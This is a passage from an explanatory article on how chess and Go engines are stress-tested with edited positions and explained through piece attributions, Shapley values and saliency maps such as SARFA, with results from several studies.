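The referee may make the same mistakes as the engine under test, especially if both are versions of KataGo. To reduce this risk, Lan and colleagues also played the best move from the original board on the edited board and had the referee evaluate the result. If this evaluation was better for the player than the referee's own estimate for the edited board, they used it instead. This lets them catch a network's mistakes even when the referee uses the same network.

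An engine's evaluation counts as wrong if it is within 0.15 of the referee's on the original board but at least 0.5 away on the edited one. A move counts as wrong if the engine chooses a good move on the original board but its choice on the edited board lowers the win probability by at least 0.5. The original move must also still be good on the edited board, and the new move must be bad on both boards, so a human checker can compare a known good move with a bad one.

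#### Searching for failures

A single game yields about 600,000 edited positions, too many to examine with an 800-visit referee. Lan and colleagues cut the work in two ways.

The first is a backward search. A stone that would gain something late in a game would usually have gained something earlier too, when the area around it was less settled. The program therefore starts from the final position and works back, and once it finds that a stone is useful, it doesn't test that stone in earlier positions. This shortcut is exact only under certain assumptions, for example that an extra stone never hurts its owner, which holds in most Go positions.

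The second is a filter. Let v be the evaluation of the engine under test. In a successful case, v(x′) differs from V(x′) by at least 0.5, while V(x′) differs from V(x) by at most 0.1. It follows that

|v(x′) − V(x)| ≥ 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4

The referee has already calculated V(x), so this check needs only one evaluation by the engine being tested. The filter removes more than 99 per cent of the candidates before the referee evaluates them. For networks without search, the whole procedure was usually over a hundred times faster than trying every candidate.

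#### What they found

The main tests used 99 games between professionals, between AI programs, or between a professional and a program. Adding up to two stones led the networks of four Go engines, run without search, to a badly wrong evaluation in at least 98 per cent of games and a losing move in at least 92 per cent. For KataGo with search, Lan and colleagues used 19 games AlphaGo Zero played against itself. The table shows the share of those 19 games in which they found at least one failure.

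| Visits | Wrong evaluation, one stone | Wrong evaluation, up to two | Losing move, one stone | Losing move, up to two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 89% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 89% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 84% | 89% | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 53% | 58% | 21% | 68% |

According to the paper's abstract, KataGo plays a losing move in 58 per cent of games at 50 visits. In the results table, the figure for moves is 68 per cent, and 58 per cent is the figure for evaluations. The sample is so small that the difference is only two games, 13 against 11.

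In one of these positions, KataGo at 50 visits correctly plays a move that kills a large white group. After the program adds two pointless stones far from the fight, KataGo saves four of its own stones instead and lets the white group live.

These percentages are much higher than the chance that any one edit will cause a mistake. A game counts as a failure if just one of hundreds of thousands of edits causes a mistake, and at 50 visits the search for losing moves queried KataGo about 90,000 times per game. An error this large might therefore appear in the most striking of thousands of edits, even though an ordinary control stone will rarely produce one.

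Lan and colleagues then asked three amateur players to check 100 of the examples. With a little thought, the players confirmed that the added stones were meaningless in 90 per cent of cases, and they accepted the rest after longer discussion. They could confirm every losing move as a mistake when the network had played without search, but only 70 per cent when it had used search. Search removes the most obvious errors first, so the remaining ones are harder for a person to verify. For the moves they couldn't confirm, the evidence that KataGo went wrong comes largely from the referee.

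### When the last move is the real cause

Many of these failures depended on the order of the moves as well as the stones on the board. Go networks of this type receive recent moves or positions along with the current position. AlphaGo Zero's network, for instance, received the latest eight positions. This usually helps, because the last move is a good clue to where the next one should go. But Lan and colleagues added their stones at the end of the game record, so the latest move given to the network was in a part of the board where nothing was happening. In the example with the large white group, KataGo's network finds the right move when the record ends with a white stone near the fight, even though the two pointless stones are still there.

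To reduce this effect, they evaluated each board twice, once with the original record and once with the moves reordered so that different ones came last. They then averaged the two sets of move probabilities. For the network alone, the success rate against moves fell from 84 to 58 per cent with one stone, and from 100 to 89 per cent with up to two. The move history therefore explains some of the failures and may contribute to the rest, because the misleading record still supplies half of the average.

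Leela's network receives the seven preceding positions as well as the current one (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*), but an edited board has no real history. If the tester removes a knight but keeps the old record, the knight is present in all seven earlier positions and then disappears without a capture. Removing it from those positions too could make the moves between them impossible. Jenner and colleagues tried leaving the history blank, repeating the current board, and inventing a legal sequence of moves. Leela's output usually changed little, but in some positions it changed a lot for no clear reason. They then retrained the network slightly so that it behaved the same with or without a history, and this version played as well as the original.

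That network is convenient for experiments, though the results strictly apply to the retrained version. With an ordinary engine, the tester can take these precautions:

- Treat the original and edited boards alike. If the original keeps its game record and the edited board has none, Δ includes the effect of losing the record.
- Evaluate the unedited board both with its record and without it. The difference is due to history alone, and an edit needs to have a clearly larger effect.
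- When adding a stone in Go, put it earlier in the record so that the real last move stays last.
- Watch for passes. Adding one stone without changing the turn requires a pass in the record, which is rare before the end of a game.

History can also affect the true value of a position. In chess, a player can claim a draw after a threefold repetition or after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. In Go, the rules restrict moves that recreate an earlier board. The relevant history should be the same on both boards.

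### Boards unlike those in training

In *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) argue that explanation methods based on small changes are not viable for chess. Altering a few pixels in a photograph leaves its subject recognisable, but moving one chess piece often changes the whole nature of the position, so it is unclear what would count as a small edit.

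This is a serious problem for giving each piece a fixed share of the evaluation. It matters less for an edited pair, which is used only to measure how the evaluation changes. If moving a bishop one square allows mate, a large Δ is correct, and a referee engine can confirm it.

Hammersborg and Strümke instead suggest training a copy of the network together with a mask that hides as many pieces as possible, while the copy learns to reproduce the original network's move probabilities. The copy can't use the hidden pieces, but the original network may, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the engine people actually use.

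An edited board may also be unlike anything seen in training. If so, the engine's evaluation might be close to a guess, and Δ would reflect the network's error more than the value of the missing piece. Most small edits probably avoid this problem. Leela's training games include deliberate randomness, as Sandmann and colleagues describe, so they contain weaker moves too. A tree search also evaluates many positions that follow a poor move. A board with one pawn missing often resembles a position from another game.

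Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested a network on combinations of pieces that were missing from its training data. They trained it to predict Stockfish's preferred move in over 500 million positions. They had removed every board where one side had more pieces of one type than it starts with, such as three white queens, or had two bishops on the same colour of square. In puzzles with these excluded combinations, the network matched Stockfish's first choice 67.7 per cent of the time, against 70.5 per cent in ordinary puzzles. Outside puzzles, the match rate fell further, from 56.3 per cent on ordinary boards to about 30 per cent on boards with excluded combinations. That comparison is rough because the latter boards came from later in the game. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, the network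 still made legal moves 90 per cent of the time but matched Stockfish only 2 per cent of the time.

Performance therefore falls as boards become stranger, and removing one piece from a real position changes it far less than adding a dozen knights. However, the network in these tests only predicts moves, and evaluations may be less reliable. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, found that AlphaZero's value network can generalise poorly even when its policy network plays an optimal strategy, and that the two contradicted each other in many positions. Grupen's dissertation, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), adds that search hides these failures. The objection that edited boards are too strange for the network to judge therefore applies most strongly to evaluations made without search.

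Martin and colleagues found that searching deeper clearly improved Stockfish's consistency on positions from real games, but did little on a mixture of random positions, endgames and mating problems. This is a reason to edit positions from real games and keep the edits small.

A control edit partly solves this problem because both edited boards are slightly unnatural, but it doesn't help if the real edit creates a much rarer pattern than the control does. This may have happened if the network's evaluation agrees with a long search on the original and control boards but not on the board with the real edit. The tester can then check whether the effect also appears in real games that contain the pattern. If the pattern never occurs in real games, Δ may reflect the limits of the engine's training more than the value of the piece. Those limits can also be worth studying, as with the rare cyclic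 groups that opponents have used to beat KataGo.

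## Dividing an evaluation among the pieces

An edited pair tests one piece, chosen in advance. A player who sees an evaluation of +1.5 may instead want to know how that pawn and a half is divided among all the pieces. Such a division is called an attribution, and the simplest attempt at one repeats the removal test for every piece.

### Removing one piece at a time

Stockfish has this test built in. Its "eval" command prints a board with a value under each piece, and the source code of Stockfish shows where the values come from. The program evaluates the position with its larger neural network, without searching. It then takes one piece off, evaluates again, records the difference and puts the piece back. It does this for every piece except the kings and leaves the side to move unchanged. The value of piece *i* in position *x* is

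v(i) = V(x) − V(x without i)

which is Δ with the sign reversed. Everything is from White's point of view, so a piece that helps Black has a negative value.

Sobczyk (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957*, introduced the feature with an example in which the network evaluates White as 1.54 pawns ahead. It values White's queen at 12.4 pawns and Black's at 5.0. A black pawn on e5 is valued at +0.12, slightly in White's favour, probably because it blocks one of Black's own bishops. Another black pawn, on h4, seems to help White by 1.17, but that figure is meaningless because the pawn stands between Black's rook and White's king. Removing it leaves White in check with Black to move, an illegal position that the code evaluates anyway.

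The 23 values in this example add up to +16.2, far more than the evaluation they are supposed to explain, +1.54. Values found by removing one piece at a time don't add up to the evaluation because pieces depend on each other. If two white knights both guard the square where Black threatens mate, removing either one changes little because the other still guards it, so both get a value near zero even though losing both would lose the game. But if an attack needs both a queen and a bishop, removing either one ends it, so each gets credit for the whole attack.

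### Shapley values

In 1953, the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. Spinnato applies it to chess with SHAP, a widely used program for explaining the outputs of machine-learning models.

Imagine a board with only the two kings. Put the other pieces back on their squares one at a time, in a random order, and credit each piece with the change in White's win probability when it arrives. The Shapley value of a piece is its average credit over all possible orders:

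φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here n is the number of pieces besides the kings, and the sum runs over every set S of those pieces without *i*. The function f gives White's win probability when only the kings and the listed pieces are on the board. The factorial fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the pieces in S are added before *i*.

For any order of the pieces, the credits add up to the difference between the evaluations of the full board and the bare kings, so the Shapley values do too. Two bare kings are a draw, with a win probability of 0.5, so the full board's evaluation is 0.5 plus the sum of the Shapley values. A piece that never changes the evaluation gets zero, and two pieces that always have the same effect get equal values.

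### Two rooks against a queen

Spinnato's ending with two white rooks against a black queen, used earlier to illustrate single removals, has only three pieces besides the kings, which makes eight possible boards. White's chances on each are:

| Pieces besides the kings | White's chances |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Rook e3 | 98% |
| Rook e4 | 98.3% |
| Both rooks | 99.7% |
| Queen | 1.7% |
| Queen and rook e3 | 28.3% |
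| Queen and rook e4 | 27.7% |
| All three | 50% |

Three pieces can arrive in six orders. The rook on e3 comes first in two of them and raises White's chances from 0.500 to 0.980, a credit of 0.480. In one order it arrives when only the other rook is there and adds 0.014. In another it arrives when only the queen is there and adds 0.266. In the last two orders it completes the position and adds 0.223. Its Shapley value is

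(2 × 0.480 + 0.014 + 0.266 + 2 × 0.223) / 6 = 0.281

The same calculation for the queen gives

(2 × −0.483 − 0.706 − 0.697 + 2 × −0.497) / 6 = −0.561

| Piece | Single removal | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Rook e3 | +0.22 | +0.28 |
| Rook e4 | +0.22 | +0.28 |
| Queen | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Sum | −0.06 | 0.00 |

Removing a single piece measures only what that piece adds when all the others are already on the board. The Shapley value also includes boards with other pieces missing. A rook gains most of its extra 0.06 from facing a bare king, where one rook is enough to win. The queen gains its extra share from the boards with one rook, where adding the queen lowers White's evaluation by about 0.70.

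For a player who wants to know how much worse the position would be without the e3 rook, the right figure is therefore 0.22. The 0.28 is the rook's share when the evaluation is divided among the pieces and the shares have to add up. Spinnato makes the same distinction, and it matters more when there are more pieces on the board. Removing a piece from the actual position has a weight of 1/n in the formula, so with 14 pieces it accounts for only a fourteenth of the average. Placing the piece on a board with just the kings has the same weight.

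The relative values also depend on the unit. In centipawns, the three single removals are about +260, +250 and −1,580, so the queen looks six times as valuable as a rook instead of about twice. Both methods also divide the engine's evaluation, which may be wrong. A queen usually beats a lone rook with perfect play, yet the engine gives White about 28 per cent after the removal of either rook. If it had evaluated those endings as wins for the queen, removing either rook would have lowered White's evaluation by nearly 0.50.

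### Do the values match what players know?

Spinnato tried the method on positions that illustrate familiar themes, using Stockfish 17.1.

| Position | White's chances | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| A white pawn blocks White's own mating ideas | 3% | Pawn −0.16 |
| Bishop against knight, pawns on both wings | 81% | White bishop +0.36, black knight −0.26 |
| Bishop hemmed in by pawns | 11% | White bishop +0.27, black knight −0.40 |
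| Black rook shut in by pawns | 98% | White rook +0.56, black rook −0.32 |
| Both queens pinned | 99.9% | White queen +0.58, white bishop +0.41, black rook −0.27, black queen −0.23 |
| White mates without needing the knight | 99.9% | White knight +0.02 |

These values agree with what a coach would say. The bishop is worth more than the knight in the open ending and less in the blocked one. The pinned black queen is worth less than the rook beside it. In the last position, Black captures the knight and White mates on the next move.

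But Spinnato picked the positions to show these themes, and some of the numbers have other causes as well. A lone knight cannot force mate, so it adds nothing to a board with only the kings, and White's queen and rook win without it, so almost any knight would get a low value there. The black rook's value probably understates how badly placed it is, because the pawns that shut it in are missing from many of the boards in the average. Removing the rook from the real position, or moving it to an open file, would be a more direct test.

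Stockfish also had up to five seconds to search each original position but only a tenth of a second for each edited one. A difference between the two evaluations can therefore come partly from the difference in search time, not only from the edit.

#### Comparing two engines

Attribution can also show where two engines disagree. Spinnato compared Stockfish with Leela on a position from a 2018 game between Stockfish and AlphaZero. Stockfish gives White a 91 per cent chance and Leela 67 per cent. White's advanced rook is worth +0.41 for Stockfish and +0.35 for Leela, while Black's cornered queen is worth −0.30 and −0.35. These two differences account for 0.11 of the 0.24 gap. White's queen gets nearly the same value from both engines.

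That makes the two pieces a good place to start looking, but one position doesn't establish that the engines value rooks differently in general. The values are also estimates, because the position has 16 pieces besides the kings, which makes 65,536 possible boards, and Spinnato's program evaluated at most 10,000 per position. Repeating the calculation with new samples would show how much of the 0.11 is noise.

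#### Kings, illegal boards and full boards

No engine can evaluate a board without a king, so the attribution assigns the kings no value. In a game between Denis Khismatullin and Pavel Eljanov, White's best move was a quiet king move, and the attribution doesn't show why. A tester could instead shift the king by one square and treat the original and changed positions as an ordinary edited pair.

Many of the other boards are illegal, usually because a king is in check when it is the other side's turn. Spinnato's program then gives the move to the other player. If the position is still invalid, it uses a win probability of 0.5. Both repairs can distort the result. An extra turn may win a queen, and 0.5 is a poor estimate for a board on which one side has an extra rook. The errors will be concentrated in the values of pieces that shield a king, which are often the pieces a player wants to evaluate.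 Counting the repaired boards for each piece would help identify values that rely on many of them and should be distrusted.

Each additional piece doubles the number of boards. Spinnato puts the practical limit at about 14 pieces besides the kings, or 16,384 boards, which took around five minutes on a laptop. The opening position has 30 such pieces and therefore over a billion boards, which would take more than three years at a tenth of a second each. Beyond the limit, a program has to sample. In *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson (2024) describes the usual method of adding the features in many random orders and averaging the credits. He also describes testing any attribution by removing the pieces it ranks lowest and seeing whether the advantage survives.

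### Average values over many positions

A player deciding whether a rook is generally worth a bishop and two pawns needs an average across positions. One way to get it is to remove one piece at a time and average the changes in the engine's evaluation. In *PAWN*, Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026) did this with Stockfish 17 for about 12 million pieces in positions from grandmaster games. They took the median change for each type of piece and divided it by the median for a pawn.

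Another way is to leave the boards alone and fit a formula to them. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, took positions from 10,000 games that AlphaZero played against itself. For each position they counted how many more pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens one side had, and looked for the weights *w* that best predicted the result:

predicted result = tanh(w₀ + w₁ · pawns + w₂ · knights + w₃ · bishops + w₄ · rooks + w₅ · queens)

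The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1, a loss, to 1, a win. Dividing each other piece's weight by the pawn's weight gives its value in pawns. The study repeated this for versions of chess with altered rules, including one in which pawns can also move sideways.

| Source of the values (pawn = 1) | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
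| Tomašev and colleagues, ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| Tomašev and colleagues, sideways pawns | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |
| Tang and colleagues, single removals | 3.29 | 3.54 | 3.77 | 5.14 |

Under the removal method, a queen is worth barely five pawns. Tang and colleagues suspect this is because Stockfish's scale is tied to the chance of winning. A player who has lost a knight for nothing is already close to losing the game, so losing a queen instead cannot make the expected result much worse. The fitted formula avoids this because tanh flattens as the advantage grows, so the weights inside it can keep rising. The low figure therefore mostly reflects the scale and is a poor guide to trades such as a queen for a rook and two pawns.

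Tomašev and colleagues derived their weights from game results. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2021) instead fitted the same kind of formula to AlphaZero's evaluations, using its value network's output for 100,000 positions, and repeated the fit at different points in training. The weights moved towards the traditional values and were close to them after 128,000 training steps. AlphaZero learned without human games, so this is good evidence that the traditional values reflect chess itself and not just human habit.

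Neither fit can give the value of a particular knight. Tang and colleagues' data give some idea of how much an average leaves out. They trained one model that used only a piece's type, colour and square to predict the effect of removing it, and its predictions were off by 0.78 pawns on average. A second model, which also received the rest of the board, was off by 0.65. For two black bishops on g7, one blocked by White's pawns and one taking part in an attack, the second model predicted values of 4.5 and 9.5 pawns, while the first predicted 5.4 for both.

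#### Pieces on particular squares

In *On The Value of Chess Squares* (2023), Gupta, Maharaj and colleagues estimated a value for each combination of piece and square, such as a white knight on f5. They evaluated positions from over 2,000 grandmaster games with Stockfish and gave every piece in a position the evaluation of the whole position. They then trained a small neural network to predict this evaluation from the piece's colour, type and square. White knights had the lowest values in White's corners, a1 and h1, and higher values as they advanced. In Magnus Carlsen's games, positions with a white knight on f5 were mostly good for White.

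This study didn't remove any pieces, so it shows which squares correlate with good positions, not what the piece contributes. A knight often reaches f5 because White already controls the centre and Black has no pawn to chase it away, so the value for f5 includes those advantages too. To separate the square's value from them, a tester could collect positions with a knight on f5, move the knight to another safe square and compare the evaluations.

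### Named features

Players also explain positions with ideas that belong to no single piece, such as king safety or mobility. McGrath and colleagues fitted AlphaZero's evaluations to six features, including these two, calculated with formulas from an old version of Stockfish. Material began to matter after about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility after about 32,000. Space began to matter late in training and had a small weight.

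Pálsson's dissertation includes a study with Yngvi Björnsson that applies Shapley values to features. According to Spinnato's summary, they divided Stockfish's evaluation among features such as material, passed pawns and king safety, and compared the program's neural network with its older handwritten evaluation. The method is suited to asking whether White is better because of an extra pawn or because of Black's exposed king, which a list of piece values cannot answer directly.

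Dividing an evaluation among features such as king safety, rather than among pieces, gives a result that is less directly tied to the engine. A tester cannot remove king safety on its own, as they can a rook, because moving a pawn away from the king also changes the pawn structure and opens lines for the rooks. To switch features on and off separately, the tester needs a second model that takes the features as inputs and imitates the engine. Pálsson calls the closeness of that imitation the model's faithfulness, and notes that simpler models are easier to understand but usually less faithful. If the list of features leaves out one that the engine's network relies on, the credit may go to whichever listed feature tends to occur with it.

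### Why Go needs a different unit

It is natural to assign a value to a chess rook because it keeps its powers wherever it stands. A Go stone has no powers of its own, so the effect of removing it depends on the stones around it. Removing one stone from a safe group of twelve may change nothing, while removing its neighbour may kill the other eleven.

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game and Let People Learn*, therefore credit combinations of stones. Their measure is easiest to see in the rook ending. One rook raises White's chances from 50 to about 98 per cent, so two separate gains of that size would take them far above 100. The effect of having both is

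0.997 − 0.980 − 0.983 + 0.500 = −0.466

This negative number means that the second rook largely repeats the work of the first. The general formula for a set of stones S is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T)

where the sum runs over every subset T of S, including the empty set and S itself, and v(T) is the evaluation when only the stones in T remain. A Shapley value is what results from splitting each of these effects equally among its members, so the combinations hold information that the Shapley values average away.

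Zhou and colleagues used KataGo's value network without search and measured White's advantage as the logarithm of White's odds of winning. They chose five white and five black stones on each board, left the others in place, and evaluated all 1,024 positions made by keeping or removing each of the ten. They also accounted for effects that need only one of several stones, as when either of two stones would give a group its second eye. Most combinations had almost no effect, but 100 to 250 per board mattered, which was too many for a person to learn from. So they calculated the overall credit for 50 smaller shapes that professional players helped to choose.

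Some of the results made sense to the professionals. In one game, adding a third white stone to a shape lowered the shape's value, and the players agreed that the stone was a wasted move. But they could not say why two shapes with two stones in common came out at +1.00 and −1.15, one good for White and the other for Black.

It is too early to treat the puzzling shapes as new knowledge about Go. KataGo's evaluation levelled off when one colour had many more stones than the other, so Zhou and colleagues subtracted the average evaluation for each difference in stone count. They also set their program to favour explanations with few, simple combinations. Both choices affect which shapes receive credit. The network also evaluated boards with up to ten stones missing, where its errors are probably larger. Running a search on the most important of those boards would show whether the effect remains.

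KataGo itself divides the score among the points of the board. Its network predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, and these predictions add up to roughly the final score before komi. They show where each side is expected to score, but not which stones secured that area. For example, if a single white stone keeps a large black area from being safe, the predictions show that the area is uncertain but don't single out the stone.

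Go lacks an attribution that uses whole groups as its units. It may be better to change whether a group lives than to remove it, because taking off twelve stones is like passing twelve times, and the evaluation would drop to near zero whatever the group was doing. For each unsettled group, the tester would find a stone that can be shifted by one point to turn the group from alive to dead, then measure the change in KataGo's score lead. Shifting a stone keeps the number of turns equal. Four such groups give only 16 boards, few enough to calculate exact Shapley values in points. The hard part is finding shifts that settle one group without affecting its neighbours, since weak groups are often fighting each other.

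## Finding which pieces a move depends on

Players reviewing a game often want to know why the engine chose a particular move. Dividing the evaluation among the pieces doesn't explain the choice, because a piece can matter greatly to the evaluation and have nothing to do with the best move. Spinnato acknowledges that players can't work out what to do from piece values.

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which Stockfish, playing White, moves a bishop to b6, where it traps Black's queen on c7 and rook on a5. The move works because a white knight on a4 guards b6. White's queen is on d1 and takes no part. Removing White's queen makes the position far worse for White, but it lowers the value of all White's moves by a similar amount, so Bb6 is still about as good compared with the others. If the knight is removed instead, Bb6 no longer works.

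To see this difference, a tester needs the engine's evaluation of every legal move as well as of the position. In this section, Q(x, a) is the engine's evaluation of playing move *a* in position *x*, and a* is the move it chose.

### Earlier measures

A saliency map shades each part of a network's input by how much it affects the output. In a board game, a program can make one by removing each piece in turn and scoring the change. Puri and colleagues set out to improve the saliency measures from two 2018 studies of agents that play Atari video games. Greydanus and colleagues blurred one small circle of the screen at a time, and Iyer and colleagues masked whole objects.

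Greydanus and colleagues used two scores, one for the evaluation V and one for π, the list of probabilities the agent gives to its moves:

½ (V(x) − V(x′))² and ½ ‖π(x) − π(x′)‖²

Iyer and colleagues looked only at the chosen move:

Q(x, a*) − Q(x′, a*)

The first and last of these formulas give White's queen a high score, because removing it lowers V and lowers Q for every move, not just Bb6. The formula for π has a different problem. Removing Black's pawn on c6 makes another white move, Bb4, much better. This changes the move probabilities, so the pawn gets a high score even though Bb6 is just as good without it.

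### SARFA step by step

Puri and colleagues call their alternative SARFA, for Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution. It scores each piece as follows:

1. Take the moves that are legal both with and without the piece. Convert their evaluations on each board into shares that add up to 1, using the softmax function. The chosen move's share is P(x) = exp(Q(x, a*)) / Σ exp(Q(x, a)), where the sum runs over all these moves.
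2. Subtract the chosen move's share on the edited board from its share on the original: Δp = P(x) − P(x′).
3. Leave out the chosen move and calculate the shares of the remaining moves, R(x, a) and R(x′, a). Measure how much they differ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D = Σ R(x′, a) · ln[R(x′, a) / R(x, a)], and convert it to K = 1 / (1 + D). If the other moves keep the same shares, D is 0 and K is 1.
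4. Combine the two results with the harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low: S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp).

Suppose the engine values its three available moves at 2, 1 and 0 pawns and plays the first. That move's share is e² / (e² + e + 1), or 0.665. The table shows three possible effects of removing a piece.

| Effect of the removal | New values | New share | Δp | K | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
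| Every move loses one pawn | 1, 0, −1 | 0.665 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the chosen move gets worse | 0.5, 1, 0 | 0.307 | 0.358 | 1 | 0.53 |
| The third move gets better | 2, 1, 2 | 0.422 | 0.243 | 0.684 | 0.36 |

The first row resembles removing White's queen, the second removing the knight, and the third removing the pawn on c6. SARFA ranks them in the right order, but the pawn's score is well above zero. With K set to 1, it would have been 0.39, so step 3 lowers it by only 0.03. If a removal improved all the alternatives equally, K would be 1 and step 3 would not lower the score. Raising both alternatives by 1.5 pawns gives the same score, 0.53, as lowering the chosen move by 1.5. A high score can therefore mean either that the piece raises the value of the chosen move or that it lowers the value of the alternatives, and comparing Q(x, a*) with Q(x′, a*) shows which.

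The scores also depend heavily on the unit of evaluation, because softmax exponentiates the evaluations. The second row's score would be almost exactly 1 in centipawns, but about 0.06 after conversion to win probabilities with the Lichess formula. Two maps are comparable only if they use the same scale.

SARFA also needs a reasonable evaluation of every move, which engines do not normally produce. A tree search like KataGo's gives most of its visits to a few promising moves, so its values for the rest may be unreliable. A tester can search each move separately, with the same number of visits on the original and edited boards.

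### Do the maps help people solve puzzles?

Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000. Each puzzle came either without a map or with one of three kinds of map.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues' method | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

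Players did best with SARFA's maps, and did worse with maps from either older method than with no map. The paper's text describes Iyer and colleagues' maps as marginally better than none, but its table contradicts this on both accuracy and time. Swapping the figures for the two older methods would not resolve the contradiction, because both are below the 56.67 per cent accuracy players reached without a map.

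The study had 600 attempts, or about 150 for each row if they were split evenly. In that case, SARFA's lead of 15.7 points over no map has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 5 to 26 points. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the same players and puzzles appear many times.

The program also makes its map after Stockfish has found the solution, so the map is a hint. In one puzzle, White sacrifices the queen on h7, Black's king has to take it, and a rook gives mate on h5 because a bishop guards the escape square g6. The SARFA map highlights the queen, rook and bishop, which reveals much of the solution. A coach could give the same hint by circling those pieces, so the players' improvement doesn't show that the map reflects how Stockfish chose the move.

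A second test compares the maps directly with human judgement. For each of the 100 puzzles in the *Chess Saliency Dataset* (2020), three players rated above 2200 marked the pieces that mattered for the correct move, and a piece counted as important if most of them marked it. SARFA matched their choices better than the older methods did. It ranked a randomly chosen important piece above a randomly chosen unimportant one 92 per cent of the time, a score of 0.92. Removing a random piece that the experts had considered unimportant left the score at 0.92.

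Huber, Limmer and André (2022) point out in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that this measures agreement with people rather than fidelity to the agent. If an engine chose the right move for a reason the experts had missed, an accurate map would get a poor score. Researchers haven't settled how to judge saliency maps for image classifiers either. In a study of 166 participants, *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared people's opinions of the maps, their performance with them and mathematical measures.

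### Do the maps reflect the agent?

Checkmate can be used to test maps without relying on anyone's opinion. A piece is essential to a checkmate if the position is no longer mate without it, and a program can check this by applying the rules. *Check Mate* (Mücke and Pfahler, 2022) trained a network to recognise check and checkmate with 99 per cent accuracy and compared several kinds of map with the essential pieces.

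In one position, a black queen mates the white king on h3. Four maps based on gradients, which estimate how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, highlighted the king and queen. They gave little weight to two essential pawns, a black one guarding an escape square and a white one blocking another. Removing the inputs one at a time identified the essential pieces much better. Across all the checkmates in the test, its correlation with the essential pieces was about 0.95, against 0.47 to 0.72 for the gradient methods. Removal has an advantage here because the definition of "essential" is itself based on removing pieces. The network also only classifies positions and doesn't choose moves.

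#### Scrambling the network

Huber and colleagues tested five kinds of map on agents that play four Atari games. First they replaced the network's learned settings with random ones, layer by layer, starting with the output layer. A map that reflects what the agent has learned should then change considerably. Greydanus and colleagues' maps changed little after the output layer was scrambled, although that layer has the most direct effect on the agent's decision. Scoring only the chosen action, instead of all actions together, largely fixed the problem.

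Next they covered the whole screen and gradually uncovered it, starting with the pixels that scored highest on the map. If the map is right, the agent's output should recover quickly. They measured recovery separately for the agent's estimate of the chosen action's value, which largely reflects how good the situation is, and for that action's advantage over the average action. The table compares SARFA with occlusion, a simpler method that covers part of the screen and records how far the chosen action's value falls. Higher numbers mean faster recovery and are comparable only within the same game.

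| Game | Value: occlusion | Value: SARFA | Value: random map | Advantage: occlusion | Advantage: SARFA | Advantage: random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 3.08 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 1.23 | 1.70 | 0.06 |
| Breakout | 3.16 | 1.97 | 2.13 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Frostbite | 5.65 | 1.53 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 1.22 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders | 1.01 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.13 |

In all four games, occlusion is better at finding what the value depends on, while SARFA is better at finding what the choice depends on. Pac-Man's displayed score is like White's queen in the chess example. A player doesn't need to know the score to choose the next move. The other methods still often highlighted it, because a high score indicates that the game is going well, but it didn't appear in any of the SARFA maps Huber and colleagues looked at.

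These results come from tests that used black both to make the maps and to cover the screen. When random noise covered the screen instead, SARFA's advantage score in Pac-Man fell to −0.74, below the −0.22 of a random map. SARFA maps made by blurring the screen scored 1.12 in the same test. A map therefore shows how the agent responds to one kind of change, so in chess, a map made by removing pieces may differ from one made by shifting them.

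#### Checking the story behind a map

Even an accurate saliency map needs interpretation, and *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) found that researchers rarely tested their interpretations. Of the 46 saliency-based claims it collected about game-playing agents, only three came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three such interpretations by changing the game itself, not just the pixels. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks, and a gap through the wall lets the ball reach the top rows. The gap was bright on the map, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim for gaps. If so, the gap should have stayed bright when the researchers moved the bricks sideways. Instead, its brightness depended on its position, becoming dimmer when the bricks moved left and brighter when they moved right. Moving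 the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern.

The second test used Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's own character. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, reset it at intervals, replaced it with random numbers or made it count down. The agent did worse each time, by different amounts, but the score's brightness hardly changed. The map correctly showed that the agent used the score, but not how. The third test checked whether enemies became brighter as they approached the player, as they appeared to. The researchers found no such pattern in their measurements, and moving the enemies closer had almost no effect on their brightness.

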